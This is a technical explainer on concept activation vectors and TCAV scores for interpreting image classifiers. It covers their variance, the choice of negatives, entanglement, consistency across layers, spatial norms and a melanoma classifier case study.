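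- The CAV converges on some fixed vector as N grows.

The last assumption already includes much of what an analyst would like to know, and the theorem adds the rate of convergence. The theorem also describes the case where N becomes very large while the number of activations stays fixed. In practice, an analyst may have 300 random images and a layer with several hundred thousand activations, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

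For the main image experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau used ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and Broden's pictures for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". At each value of N from 10 to 300, they trained 50 CAVs, each with a new draw from a pool of 1,000 images, and they repeated the whole procedure ten times. They then fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the results. The constant b is the variance that more random images don't remove, and for the CAV it should be zero according to the theorem. These values follow from the fitted curves for one layer:

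| CAV fitted by | CAV variance, N = 30 | CAV variance, N = 300 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 30 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.052 | 0.038 |
| Linear SVM | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| Difference of means | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.042 | 0.022 |

The variance of the difference of means falls about sevenfold, not far from the tenfold drop expected in theory. The variance of the linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, barely falls. This is a problem because the SVM is the default in the original TCAV software. The SVM result also doesn't fit the paper's summary that variance falls roughly as 1/N for every method. This is probably because the software trains the SVM in small random steps, so it can produce different vectors even from the same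 images.

The experiments also covered a network that predicts income from census records, language models applied to film reviews, and models that combine images and text. In all of them, the CAV became steadier with more random examples, but the scores sometimes did not. For the concept "female" in the income network, with an SVM at an early layer, the fitted curve for the score levels off at a standard deviation of 0.27. One run could easily give a score of 0.7 and the next 0.4, and adding random records would not reduce that variation much.

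The concept images are a sample too, so adding more random images can't remove all the variation in the results. Schnoor and colleagues treat both groups as random and show that the variance of the difference of means has one part for each group, and each part shrinks only as its own group grows. With 30 images in each group and a similar spread, about half of the variance comes from the concept images and would remain even with a million random images. Small changes to the concept images can also alter the scores.

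### Why the score can keep moving

In the two-neuron example, tilting the CAV from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8) lowered the TCAV score from 0.75 to 0.50. A tilt of only half a degree, from (0.710, 0.704) to (0.704, 0.710), has the same effect. The first photograph's sensitivity is the first entry of the CAV minus the second, so it changes sign when the second entry becomes the larger.

Wenkmann and Garreau call such photographs borderline points. In their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off, while the CAV continued to become more stable. Using more photographs of zebras doesn't solve the problem, because every photograph in a run shares the same CAV, so the borderline ones tend to flip together instead of cancelling out.

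The variance remains high indefinitely only if some photographs have a sensitivity of exactly zero along the settled CAV. For the other photographs, the sign of the sensitivity eventually stops flipping, but this can take many random images. If a photograph's sensitivity would settle at 0.05, and with N random images it varies around this value with a standard deviation of 1/√N, it has the wrong sign in 39 percent of runs with 30 random images, 19 percent with 300 and 0.3 percent with 3,000. An experiment that stops at 300 can't distinguish a permanent plateau from a slow decline, but the variance is a problem for an analyst with 300 images in either case.

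The extreme case occurs at the end of the network, where the back part can be linear. A step along the CAV then has the same effect on every input, as Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, so the sensitivities all have the same sign and the score can only be 0 or 1. Even a concept with almost no influence gets one of these scores, and another batch of random images may produce the other. For the same reason, scores tend to become more extreme towards the last layers, so a higher score there need not mean that the concept matters more.

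### Counting each photograph by degree

Schnoor and colleagues proposed their smooth alternative to the all-or-nothing count, α-TCAV, in May 2026. The score is the average of

Φ(αS(x))

over the photographs of the class. Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, rises from 0 to 1, and the parameter α sets how steeply. As α approaches zero, every photograph counts as 0.5, and as α grows without limit, the original TCAV score returns.

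At α = 1, the smooth score averages 0.65 over the four photographs in the two-neuron example with the original CAV and 0.48 with the tilted one. It changes by about 0.16, while the original score changes by 0.25. The advantage is much greater for the half-degree tilt, which lowers the smooth score by only 0.005.

A fixed value such as α = 1 is arbitrary, however, because the scale of the sensitivities depends on the layer and the length of the CAV. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its standard error τ(x), which is the standard deviation it would have if the analyst kept redrawing the images for the CAV. The score becomes the average of

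Φ(κS(x)/τ(x))

which amounts to choosing α = κ/τ(x) separately for each photograph.

With a difference of means, τ(x) is easy to estimate. The dot product of one zebra photograph's gradient with the activations of each striped and random image gives one number per image. The photograph's sensitivity, S, is the average of these numbers for the striped images minus their average for the random ones. Its standard error, τ, is the usual one for a difference between two averages, so S/τ is an ordinary t-statistic.

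They recommend two values of κ. With κ = 1, written α†, each photograph contributes to the score the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and no prior opinion about that sensitivity. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), written α*, the score has the same expected value as the average of s runs that divide the images among them.

To apply this to the two-neuron example, suppose that each entry of the CAV has an independent standard error of 0.2. The first photograph's sensitivity of 0.2 then has a standard error of 0.28, so with κ = 1 it counts as 0.76. The class scores are:

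| Score | CAV (0.8, 0.6) | CAV (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Original TCAV | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| α = 1 for every photograph | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| κ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| κ = 1/2, to match five runs | 0.69 | 0.49 |

With κ = 1, the smoothed score falls almost as far as the original score. The tilt moves each entry of the CAV by a full standard error, and smoothing can't remove such a real difference in direction. Smoothing mainly helps when a tiny change in the CAV pushes photographs' sensitivities across zero.

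### One vector from all the images, or many from a few

Kim and colleagues dealt with unstable scores by averaging over many runs, typically 500. Wenkmann and Garreau found support for this when they divided 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs. With more runs, the averaged score varied less, even though each run had fewer images. They recommend many runs of modest size for a stable score. If the analyst needs the CAV itself, for instance to alter the network's behaviour, they recommend a difference of means with as many random images as is practical.

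Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the images among several CAVs makes each one noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose one CAV is trained on all the images, and a photograph's true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero. Its estimated sensitivity will be positive 98 percent of the time. If the analyst splits the same images among ten CAVs, each has a standard error √10 times as large and only 74 percent of the signs are positive, so the averaged score is stable partly because it is closer to 0.5.

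They also prove, for normally distributed CAVs with a known covariance, that the α* score has the same expected value as the averaged score and no larger variance. The α* score is the expected value of the averaged score given the CAV from all the images, so it doesn't depend on which images end up in which run. For a photograph with a true sensitivity of zero, its variance is about a third lower. Computing it also takes one CAV instead of s.

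The two papers agree more than their advice suggests, because the first examines only how much the score varies and the second also examines the value it varies around. Schnoor and colleagues also split the concept images along with the random ones, whereas Kim and colleagues reused the same concept images in every run. Splitting 30 photographs of stripes among ten runs would leave three per run, which is plainly too few. Random images are easy to get, so an analyst can give each run plenty of new ones, and the objection is then much weaker. But if every run reuses the same 30 photographs of stripes, the variation between runs reflects only the noise from the random images, and the averaged score looks more certain than 30 photographs can justify.

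Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on ten attributes and ten species from the CUB bird photographs, redrawing the set of images 250 times for each setting. The original score varied most. The α* score matched the average of five runs and varied less. Smoothing hardly changed which attributes ranked highest, so an analyst who only wants to know whether stripes matter more than dots may not need it.

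The same experiment shows that a precise score can still depend on how the reference CAV is built. The researchers built one reference from all the birds with an attribute and all the birds without it. They built another by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averaging across species. The first can pick up differences between species as well as the attribute. The number of photographs with a positive sensitivity sometimes differed considerably between the two references. For some of the smoothed scores, the error relative to the second reference grew slightly as the number of images increased, because the CAVs moved closer to the first.

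### Other ways to fit the vector

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, compute the CAV as the mean activation of the concept images minus the mean activation of all the images, both concept and random. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, had already proposed a "PatternCAV", which for yes-or-no concept labels is the mean activation of the concept images minus that of the random images. With N random and n concept images, the first vector is N/(N + n) times the second, so the two point in the same direction and give the same TCAV score.

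Speed is one reason to prefer them to an SVM. For ResNet-50, Schmalwasser and colleagues report an average of 1.1 seconds per CAV, compared with 135 seconds for the SVM. They used 60 concept images and repeated each test with 30 sets of 60 random images. The average cosine similarity between CAVs for the same concept was 0.82 with their method and 0.40 with the SVM. For vectors of length 1, an average similarity of 0.40 corresponds to a total variance of 0.60, close to the SVM's figures in the first table. Their vectors separated new concept images from random ones with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 87 percent for the SVM's.

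The similarity of 0.82 slightly overstates how consistent the difference of means is. All 30 CAVs used the same 60 concept images, so any peculiarities of those images made the CAVs more similar. Using new concept images in each run would have been a harder test.

A stable vector is also no use if it points in the wrong direction. Pahde and colleagues argue that a classifier's weights often do, because they are chosen to separate two groups, and the best way to do that is to put less weight on activations that vary for unrelated reasons. In the earlier example with two datasets, a concept raised two activations by the same amount in both, but the classifier's vectors pointed along (1, 9) and (9, 1). The difference of means points along (1, 1) in both cases, which is the concept's actual effect.

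To test this on real networks, they added known concepts to pictures, such as a printed date on photographs of skin. Comparing the activations for the same picture with and without the concept gave them the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and for three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's vector was, although the SVM separated the two groups better. An analyst who picks the CAV with the highest accuracy may therefore pick the one further from the true direction.

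Their argument assumes that the other features in the pictures are unrelated to the concept, which is often false for photographs from a search engine. Suppose that stripes raise neuron 1 by 1 and cloth raises neuron 2 by 1, and that cloth appears in 80 percent of the striped photographs and 20 percent of the random ones. The difference of means is (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees away from the direction for stripes. If each activation otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best linear classifier is only 2 degrees away, because neuron 1 separates the groups almost perfectly and cloth adds little information. The difference of means is therefore better when other features only add noise, but it can be worse when they tend to appear with the concept.

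### A step instead of a slope

The sensitivity is a slope, so it may not predict the effect of a larger step. In the two-neuron example, a small step along the CAV raised the first photograph's logit, but a step of length 1 lowered it. Pfau and colleagues' method, RCAV, instead moves the activations a fixed distance along the CAV, runs the back part of the network and records the change in the class's probability.

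The score then depends on the length of the step. For a step of length t along (0.8, 0.6), each logit in the example changes by St − 0.48t². A very short step raises three of the four logits, so the score is 0.75. The score falls to 0.5 for a step of length 1, 0.25 for length 2 and 0 for length 3. Each score is correct for its step length. One sensible choice of length is the distance between the average activations of the concept images and the random ones, since that is roughly how far apart striped and ordinary pictures lie. Much longer steps may produce activations that no real picture would.

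Pfau and colleagues tested which measure is more accurate by training a network on microscope pictures of lymph nodes, after raising the contrast of those showing cancer. They then changed the contrast of test pictures by 3 percent and recorded how much each prediction moved. RCAV put 92 percent of pairs of pictures in the right order of sensitivity, while the slope put 45 percent in the right order and guessing would give 50 percent. The gap was smaller at three later layers, where RCAV scored 83 to 91 percent and the slope scored 68 to 70 percent.

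They attribute the advantage to the step, which takes the network's curvature into account, but their own results cast doubt on that. At the layer where the slope ordered 45 percent of the pairs correctly, a step a hundredth as long still ordered 81 percent correctly. The average effect shrank in proportion to the step, so the network's average response was close to linear over that range. Some of the improvement probably comes from another difference, such as measuring the class's probability instead of its logit.

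The direction of the step matters too. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep*, distinguish the direction that best detects a concept from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. They follow Pahde and colleagues in using the second direction for the step, whereas a classifier's weights are suited to detection.

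### What many runs can establish

A meaningless concept can pass the t-test that Kim and colleagues apply to the average score, because all the runs share the same concept images. The test also lets trivial differences from 0.5 pass, but that is a less serious weakness.

Suppose an analyst uses 30 random photographs as a concept and compares them with 30 new random photographs in each run. The fixed batch will differ from the average random photograph by chance, and this difference will affect every run. If it is one standard error in the direction that raises the zebra logit, the sensitivity will be positive in about 84 percent of runs. With a difference of means and a linear back part, each run scores 0 or 1, so the average score will be about 0.84. After 500 runs, the t-test will find this highly significant. Under these assumptions and with normally distributed noise, about 90 percent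 of such fake concepts would pass. Repeated runs with one meaningless concept therefore need not average 0.5, even though scores across many different ones do.

Pfau and colleagues found something similar in GoogLeNet. They tested two pairs of concept and class that seemed unrelated, colours with aprons and textures with great white sharks, at several layers. The t-test on TCAV scores was significant every time. The pairs may in fact be related, since a network might well use the colour of an apron, but a test that never returns a negative result gives an analyst little information.

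They recommend a permutation test instead. The analyst shuffles the labels of the concept images and the comparison images, fits a CAV to the shuffled groups, computes its score and repeats this several hundred times. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real CAV's score. A fake concept's CAV is equivalent to one fitted to shuffled labels, so it passes at the 5 percent level about 5 percent of the time.

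The permutation test combined with the finite step found an effect in 5 percent of cases for aprons and 13 percent for sharks. After a correction for multiple tests, it found none. Most of the improvement came from the choice of test. For sharks, the finite step with a t-test still found an effect in 93 percent of cases, while the original TCAV score with a permutation test found one in 60 percent.

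The permutation test doesn't work at the end of the network if the back part is linear. Every CAV, including the shuffled ones, then scores 0 or 1, so all the scores are equally far from 0.5 and no concept can pass, however important it is. Testing that layer requires a measure that includes the size of the sensitivities.

If a concept passes this test, its images differ from the comparison images in some consistent way that affects the logit, though that difference may be the cloth in the images rather than the stripes.

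Shuffling becomes slow in a large audit. Testing all 1,197 Broden concepts at the corrected threshold of about 0.00004 takes at least 24,000 shuffles per concept. At the speeds that Schmalwasser and colleagues measured for ResNet-50, fitting the CAVs for one concept would take about seven hours with their method and more than five weeks with an SVM.

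## A melanoma classifier and three ways a concept vector misleads

Repeated runs show how much a concept score depends on chance, but a vector that hardly changes between runs can still represent the wrong thing. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examine three reasons. A CAV can include a concept other than the labelled one, it can have different effects in different layers, and it can represent the concept in only one part of the image. They studied each problem with artificial images, then tested a classifier for melanoma, a type of skin cancer.

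### Images with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly how much a network trained on photographs relies on stripes, so Nicolson and colleagues created their own set of images, called Elements. Each image contains four objects in varying positions. In the simple version, each object is red, green or blue; a square, circle, triangle or plus sign; and solid, spotted or striped. Every combination of two or three of these properties is a class, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", which gives 69 classes. Every image belongs to several of them.

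A network can't recognise "striped triangles" from stripes alone, because an image with a striped square and a solid triangle has stripes but no striped triangle. The researchers therefore argue that an accurate network must be using the right concepts. Their small convolutional network reached 99.98 percent accuracy on new images from a larger version of the dataset, with six colours and five shapes.

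Elements also makes it easy to produce a probe dataset. The positive examples for "red" are images of four red objects with random shapes and surfaces, and the negative examples are random images.

### Red triangles

A CAV is entangled with another concept if it separates images by that concept too. For example, the CAV v for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if

a₊ · v > a₋ · v

for all activations a₊ of the positive examples for "triangle" and all activations a₋ of the negative examples. Few vectors would meet this condition without exception, so in practice Nicolson and colleagues mostly look at the cosine similarity between the CAVs for the two concepts. They trained networks on three versions of Elements:

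| Version | Rule | Similarity of the CAVs for red and triangle |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Any colour can go with any shape | Not positive |
| E2 | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | Slightly positive |
| E3 | All red objects are triangles and all triangles are red | Almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

Concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had a negative similarity. The researchers conclude that the "red" vector also means "not blue and not green", and they suggest that the network has learned that an object has only one colour. But the choice of examples could produce the same result. Suppose red, green and blue each activate their own neuron and the CAV is a difference of means. The positive examples for red contain only red objects, while the negatives contain all three colours equally, so the CAV for red points along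 (2, −1, −1) and the one for blue along (−1, −1, 2). Their similarity is −0.5, although the neurons are unrelated. With six colours it would be −0.2, and the researchers did find weaker negative similarities in the six-colour version.

They then computed TCAV scores for "striped triangles". With E1, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. With E2, red had a high score too, which Nicolson and colleagues consider misleading. The network correctly classified all 2,374 of the 5,000 test images that contain a striped triangle. Striped triangles can have any colour, so a network that needed red would miss some of them. The researchers infer that the network probably doesn't use red and that red scores high only because its CAV is entangled with triangles.

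Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red, but the network might still use it. Only triangles are red in E2, so red is a reliable sign of a triangle. Red may also be easier to detect than shape, since linear classifiers could decode colours in every layer of the Elements network but did worse on shapes in an early layer. Suppose that a network gives an object 3 points for being a triangle, 3 for stripes and 1 for being red, then subtracts 5 and accepts the object if the total is positive. A striped triangle totals 1 if it is blue and 2 if it is red. A solid red triangle totals −1 and a striped blue square totals −2. This network makes no mistakes on E2, but red raises an object's total, so a high TCAV score for red would be accurate.

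Recolouring blue striped triangles as red and measuring the change in the logit would show whether the real network works this way. Without that experiment, the similarity between the CAVs is better evidence of entanglement than the accuracy is. The examples also make entanglement likely, because if they follow the rules of E2, every positive example for "red" shows only red triangles.

Photographs cause the same problem. In CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties often appear together in pictures of men, and Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that such concepts often have similar CAVs. An image generator steered along the necktie vector may add a moustache as well as a tie. As a remedy, they train all the CAVs together and minimise

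L + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L measures how badly the vectors fit their own concepts. C has one CAV in each row, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair, and the second term is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular to one another. α sets the weight of that term. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were perpendicular or nearly so, and could still be used to recognise their concepts almost as well as before.

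This may help with editing images, but it doesn't show that the new vectors are more accurate. Pahde and colleagues had found that a vector can separate the examples better and still be further from the concept's true direction. The method also can't resolve a case like E3, where the images of red objects and the images of triangles are the same. It would produce two perpendicular vectors, and nothing in the data would determine which one represents red. *ICON decomposition* (2026) argues more broadly that such repairs each treat one symptom of the underlying problem, which is that CAVs test one concept at a time.

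### The same concept in different layers

An analyst has to choose a layer for the test, and the choice would be unimportant if a concept's CAVs had the same effect in every layer. Let f be the function that computes a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's activations a. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs v₁ (earlier) and v₂ (later) consistent if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every input. A step along v₁ must therefore always move the later layer by exactly v₂. The researchers prove that this is possible only if f is a linear function, or a linear function plus one that repeats exactly with every step of v₁.

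Real networks rarely meet this condition. Most use the function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Suppose a step adds 1 to a neuron's value before ReLU. The output rises by 1 if the value was 2, by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and not at all if it was −3, so no single v₂ can match all three changes.

The definition is stricter than TCAV requires, since the score depends only on whether the logit rises or falls. But the sign of the effect can also differ between layers. Suppose the later layer's first activation is a₁ − a₂, its second is a₂, and both layers' CAVs are (0.8, 0.6). A unit step along the earlier CAV changes the later layer's activations by (0.2, 0.6). If the logit's gradient at the later layer is (2, −1), the sensitivity is −0.2 in the earlier layer and 1.0 in the later one. Both numbers are correct because they measure the effects of different changes.

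In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the CAVs for stripes were inconsistent across layers, although they matched better than CAVs trained on random images. Some difference remained even when the researchers adjusted the later layer's vector to match the earlier one as closely as possible. They also generated images that strongly activated the CAVs for "car". The images for earlier layers showed box-like shapes, and the images for later layers showed whole sections of cars. The researchers suspect that CAVs in different layers represent different components of the same concept.

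As a result, the TCAV scores sometimes conflicted between layers. For the class "solid red squares", crosses appeared to have a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93 percent accuracy in both. In the ResNet-50, stripes appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at one late layer but no influence at earlier ones.

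To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues define a layer consistency score

S = |2p − 1|

where p is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is higher than the average score for random CAVs. S is 1 if all the layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they are evenly split.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
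| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs with a score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

A mean of 0.868 implies that, on average, about 93 percent of the layers are on the same side. If each of the eight layers in the ImageNet test had fallen on either side at random, the mean would have been about 0.27. The layers therefore usually agree. But about one in seven of the ImageNet pairs scored 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers were on the opposite side from the rest. For those pairs, an analyst who chooses the layer after seeing the scores can decide which conclusion to report.

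### A vector for one part of the picture

The activations of a convolutional layer roughly preserve the spatial layout of the image. If a layer has 14 by 14 positions with 512 numbers at each, so does the CAV. If all the rulers in the positive examples are on the left, the CAV may therefore represent "ruler on the left".

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV v spatially dependent with respect to two locations if

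a_left · v > a_right · v

for all activations a_left of images with the concept on the left and all activations a_right of images with it on the right. The locations could equally be the top and bottom, or the centre and edges. To see where a CAV is concentrated, they calculate the length of its part at each position, which they call the spatial norm. Concept sensitivity is a sum over positions, and a position with a spatial norm near zero contributes almost nothing to it.

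The researchers confirmed this with Elements images that showed the concept on only one side, and with photographs with either the middle or the edges greyed out. The spatial norms were high roughly where the concept was visible. Single CAVs for stripes also had uneven norms when the stripes were not restricted to one place in the examples. But the pattern changed with each set of random negatives, and the average over many CAVs was uniform.

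Spatial dependence can be useful if the analyst creates it deliberately. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while CAVs for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from random CAVs. This difference was correct because the class depends on location. An analyst who used only a CAV trained on examples from the right might have concluded that stripes didn't matter.

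### The melanoma classifier

The medical test follows a study of skin cancer classifiers by Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*. They were concerned that a classifier could learn to rely on features such as dark corners, which are much more common in melanoma pictures than in benign ones in ISIC 2019–2020, a widely used collection. In earlier work that they cite, a model reached an AUC of 73 percent with the lesions completely covered.

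Yan and colleagues use CAVs to convert a network's activations into concept scores, and a person can then set the model to ignore a concept such as dark corners. How well this correction works depends on the quality of the CAVs, which they took from a single layer. They did not compute TCAV scores, and their dataset was not public, so Nicolson and colleagues built a similar test instead of repeating theirs.

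The melanoma classifier was a ResNet50 trained first on ImageNet and then on ISIC 2019 pictures, where it detected melanoma with an AUC of 0.91. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) lists the 12 concepts, which came from derm7pt, a collection of skin pictures with expert labels. Five features each appear in a regular (or typical) and an irregular (or atypical) form: pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, and dots and globules. The other two are a blue-whitish veil and regression structures, which are signs that part of the lesion has faded.

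The researchers labelled three possible shortcuts by hand. "Dark corners" meant that a round aperture had left the corners black, "dark borders" meant blacked-out rectangles, and "ruler" meant any picture containing a ruler. For each concept, they used 70 images and trained 30 CAVs, each with a different random set of negatives.

### Choosing the negative examples

With random negatives, the linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50. Nicolson suggests this is likely because features such as streaks and pigment networks are too common in pictures of skin lesions for random pictures to work as negatives. If half of the random negatives showed irregular streaks, even a perfect detector would appear only 75 percent accurate.

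For each clinical feature, derm7pt also has the label "absent". When the researchers used pictures with that label as negatives, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent. This was still well below the 80 to 90 percent for the shortcuts, perhaps because rulers and black corners are simpler to recognise than irregular dots.

The TCAV scores still looked convincing. Many of the clinical concepts had consistent scores across layers, whichever negatives the researchers used. The irregular and atypical features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The scores for the shortcuts were often not significant. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the classifier worked much like a doctor and ignored rulers and dark corners.

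Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless judged the clinical scores uninterpretable. The CAVs trained with random negatives could barely detect their concepts, so their scores are weak evidence about those concepts. Their agreement with the other scores doesn't show that they are reliable, because all 30 CAVs for a concept share the same positive examples and can all encode the same unintended feature, possibly melanoma itself. Doctors treat irregular patterns as warning signs, so the pictures labelled "irregular streaks" probably include many melanomas. A CAV trained on them may point towards melanoma in general, and the melanoma logit would then rise along it whether or not the network uses streaks.

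The CAVs trained with "absent" negatives had a different problem. Opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, often had the most similar vectors, though the researchers expected them to be dissimilar. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular structures, and a zero or negative similarity with all the others. The pattern disappeared with random negatives, so the researchers suspect that the shared negatives caused it.

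A formula from Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, shows how this could happen. If the two CAVs are differences of means, their expected values, with μ for a mean activation, are

v_regular = μ_regular − μ_absent

v_irregular = μ_irregular − μ_absent

The CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels point in similar directions partly because both are calculated by subtracting the same mean activation, that of pictures without vessels. Suppose neuron 1 responds to all blood vessels, while neuron 2 is positive for irregular ones and negative for regular ones. If the mean activations are (0, 0) for absent vessels, (1, −0.5) for regular ones and (1, 0.5) for irregular ones, the two CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the melanoma logit's gradient is (1, 1) in every picture, both concepts get a TCAV score of 1, even though changing irregular vessels to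 regular ones would lower the logit.

In this example, each CAV mostly represents the presence of vessels, which is reasonable because it comes from comparing pictures with vessels to pictures without them. The similarity between opposites is therefore weaker evidence of a failed CAV than the researchers suggest. A similarity of 0.11 is also small, corresponding to an angle of 84 degrees. But their practical conclusion holds, because an analyst can't tell from a high score for "irregular vascular structures" whether the irregularity matters or only the presence of vessels. A relative CAV, with regular vessels as the negatives for irregular ones, would test irregularity better.

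Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of negatives "rather arbitrary" and consider it a largely overlooked weakness. As a worst case, they deliberately manipulated CAVs and were able to push the sensitivities for chosen classes towards the wrong sign.

### Borders, corners and a ruler

The CAVs for the shortcuts were more accurate, and their spatial norms showed more clearly what each CAV had learned. For dark corners, the norms in the earlier layers were high in the corners, as they should be. For dark borders, they were high mainly at the top, which suggested that the CAV represented a dark border in only one position.

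Nicolson and colleagues therefore retrained these CAVs after randomly flipping the pictures horizontally, vertically or both ways, so that the probe dataset would not favour one side. All three CAVs became more accurate and their scores were significant in more layers, but the norms for dark borders became only slightly more even. The researchers conclude that some bias had come from the examples, but that the network also represents dark borders unevenly.

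It was still unclear from the new scores whether the classifier used the shortcuts. Dark corners seemed to have some influence, but the scores varied widely between CAVs. The ruler's score was higher than that of random CAVs in layer3.4 but lower in layer4.2, a later layer. The CAVs' accuracy differed by less than 1 percentage point between these two layers, so it gave no reason to prefer either result.

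One reason to be wary of layer4.2, though, is that only averaging and a linear function come after it in a ResNet-50, so every CAV there has a score of 0 or 1. The researchers left this layer out of their ImageNet tests for that reason, but they used it here. The average for the ruler is the share of the 30 CAVs that point in a direction that raises the melanoma logit, however slightly, so the conflict doesn't necessarily mean that the ruler had substantial effects in opposite directions. Adding a ruler to pictures without one and measuring the change in the prediction would be a more direct test.

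### What the recommended checks can catch

Nicolson and colleagues reviewed a selection of papers that apply CAVs to medical and other images. Almost none had checked for any of the three problems, and the few that had did so only by testing more than one layer. The researchers recommend testing several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts and plotting spatial norms, alongside the usual checks of accuracy and significance.

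| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new examples | A concept that the layer doesn't encode, or negatives that often contain the concept | A CAV that recognises something that usually accompanies the concept |
| Scores in several layers | A conclusion that depends on the choice of layer | A bias in the examples, which affects every layer |
| Similarity between CAVs | Concepts that occur together, or an effect of shared negatives | Entanglement with a concept that isn't on the list |
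| Spatial norms | Examples that show the concept in only one place | A CAV for the wrong feature in the right place |

In the melanoma test, the spatial norms of the clinical CAVs were highest in the centre, where the lesion is. These CAVs therefore don't mainly represent the edge of the picture, but a CAV for "melanoma" or "large lesion" would have much the same spatial norms.

Comparing CAVs works only if the analyst knows which similarities to expect. In the ImageNet tests, the CAV for "sidewalk" was similar to those for "road", "bicycle" and "hedge". The similarity to "hedge" was unexpected, and arose because many of the example pictures show a hedge beside a path or road. An analyst could fix this flaw in the probe dataset by using different pictures of hedges.

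An analyst cannot use any of the checks to decide which layer to believe when the scores conflict. Nicolson acknowledges that two questions remain open: how to make that choice, and how to combine the sensitivities of several layers into a statement about the whole model.

### Merging the vectors across layers

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, August 2025) merges a concept's CAVs from different layers into a single Global Concept Activation Vector, then translates that vector back into each layer.

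The method first trains an autoencoder for each layer to compress that layer's CAVs to a common length, typically 4,096 numbers, and reconstruct them. Another network then makes the compressed CAVs for the same concept more alike across layers, while keeping them apart from CAVs trained on random pictures. A third network combines the concept's compressed CAVs into one vector, giving some layers more weight than others. The autoencoders turn this vector back into a CAV for each layer, and the analyst computes TCAV scores as usual.

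He and colleagues tested the method on three ImageNet classifiers, using 50 pictures per concept and 10 sets of random negatives. These are the scores for zebras, averaged over the layers, with the standard deviation between layers in brackets:

| Network | Concept | Separate CAVs | Merged CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.70 (0.04) |
| GoogLeNet | Zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.03) |
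| GoogLeNet | Dotted | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.37 (0.02) |
| ResNet50V2 | Striped | 0.59 (0.07) | 0.60 (0.05) |
| ResNet50V2 | Zigzagged | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.60 (0.05) |
| ResNet50V2 | Dotted | 0.47 (0.06) | 0.48 (0.05) |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.03) |
| MobileNetV2 | Dotted | 0.48 (0.13) | 0.41 (0.02) |

After merging, the scores vary less between layers in every row. The GoogLeNet result is also easier to interpret, because stripes now stand out clearly. In the other two networks, zigzags score about as high as stripes, both before and after merging. Either those networks respond to zigzags as much as to stripes, or the CAVs for the two patterns are entangled, and merging doesn't show which.

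The drop in variation is also weak evidence that the method works, because the third stage trains the merged vector to reduce this variation. A second part of the training objective keeps the vector close to the original CAVs. When He and colleagues removed this part, the scores fell to about 0.5 in every layer, which made them almost perfectly consistent but left them with no information about the concept.

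The scores also depend on how the analyst weights the parts of the objective. For stripes and zebras in GoogLeNet, the merged score averaged 0.70 with the standard settings, but other settings gave averages from 0.51 to 0.84. The classifier and the pictures were the same each time, so these differences don't reflect any change in how the classifier recognises zebras.

An analyst can even make the layers agree perfectly without training any more CAVs. For each picture, the analyst calculates how a tiny step along an early layer's CAV changes the activations of every later layer, and uses those changes as the later layers' vectors. By the chain rule, the sensitivity is then the same in every layer, so any error in the early layer's score is also in the later ones. In E2, for example, if the early CAV for "red" partly represented triangles, every later score would include the effect of triangles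 too.

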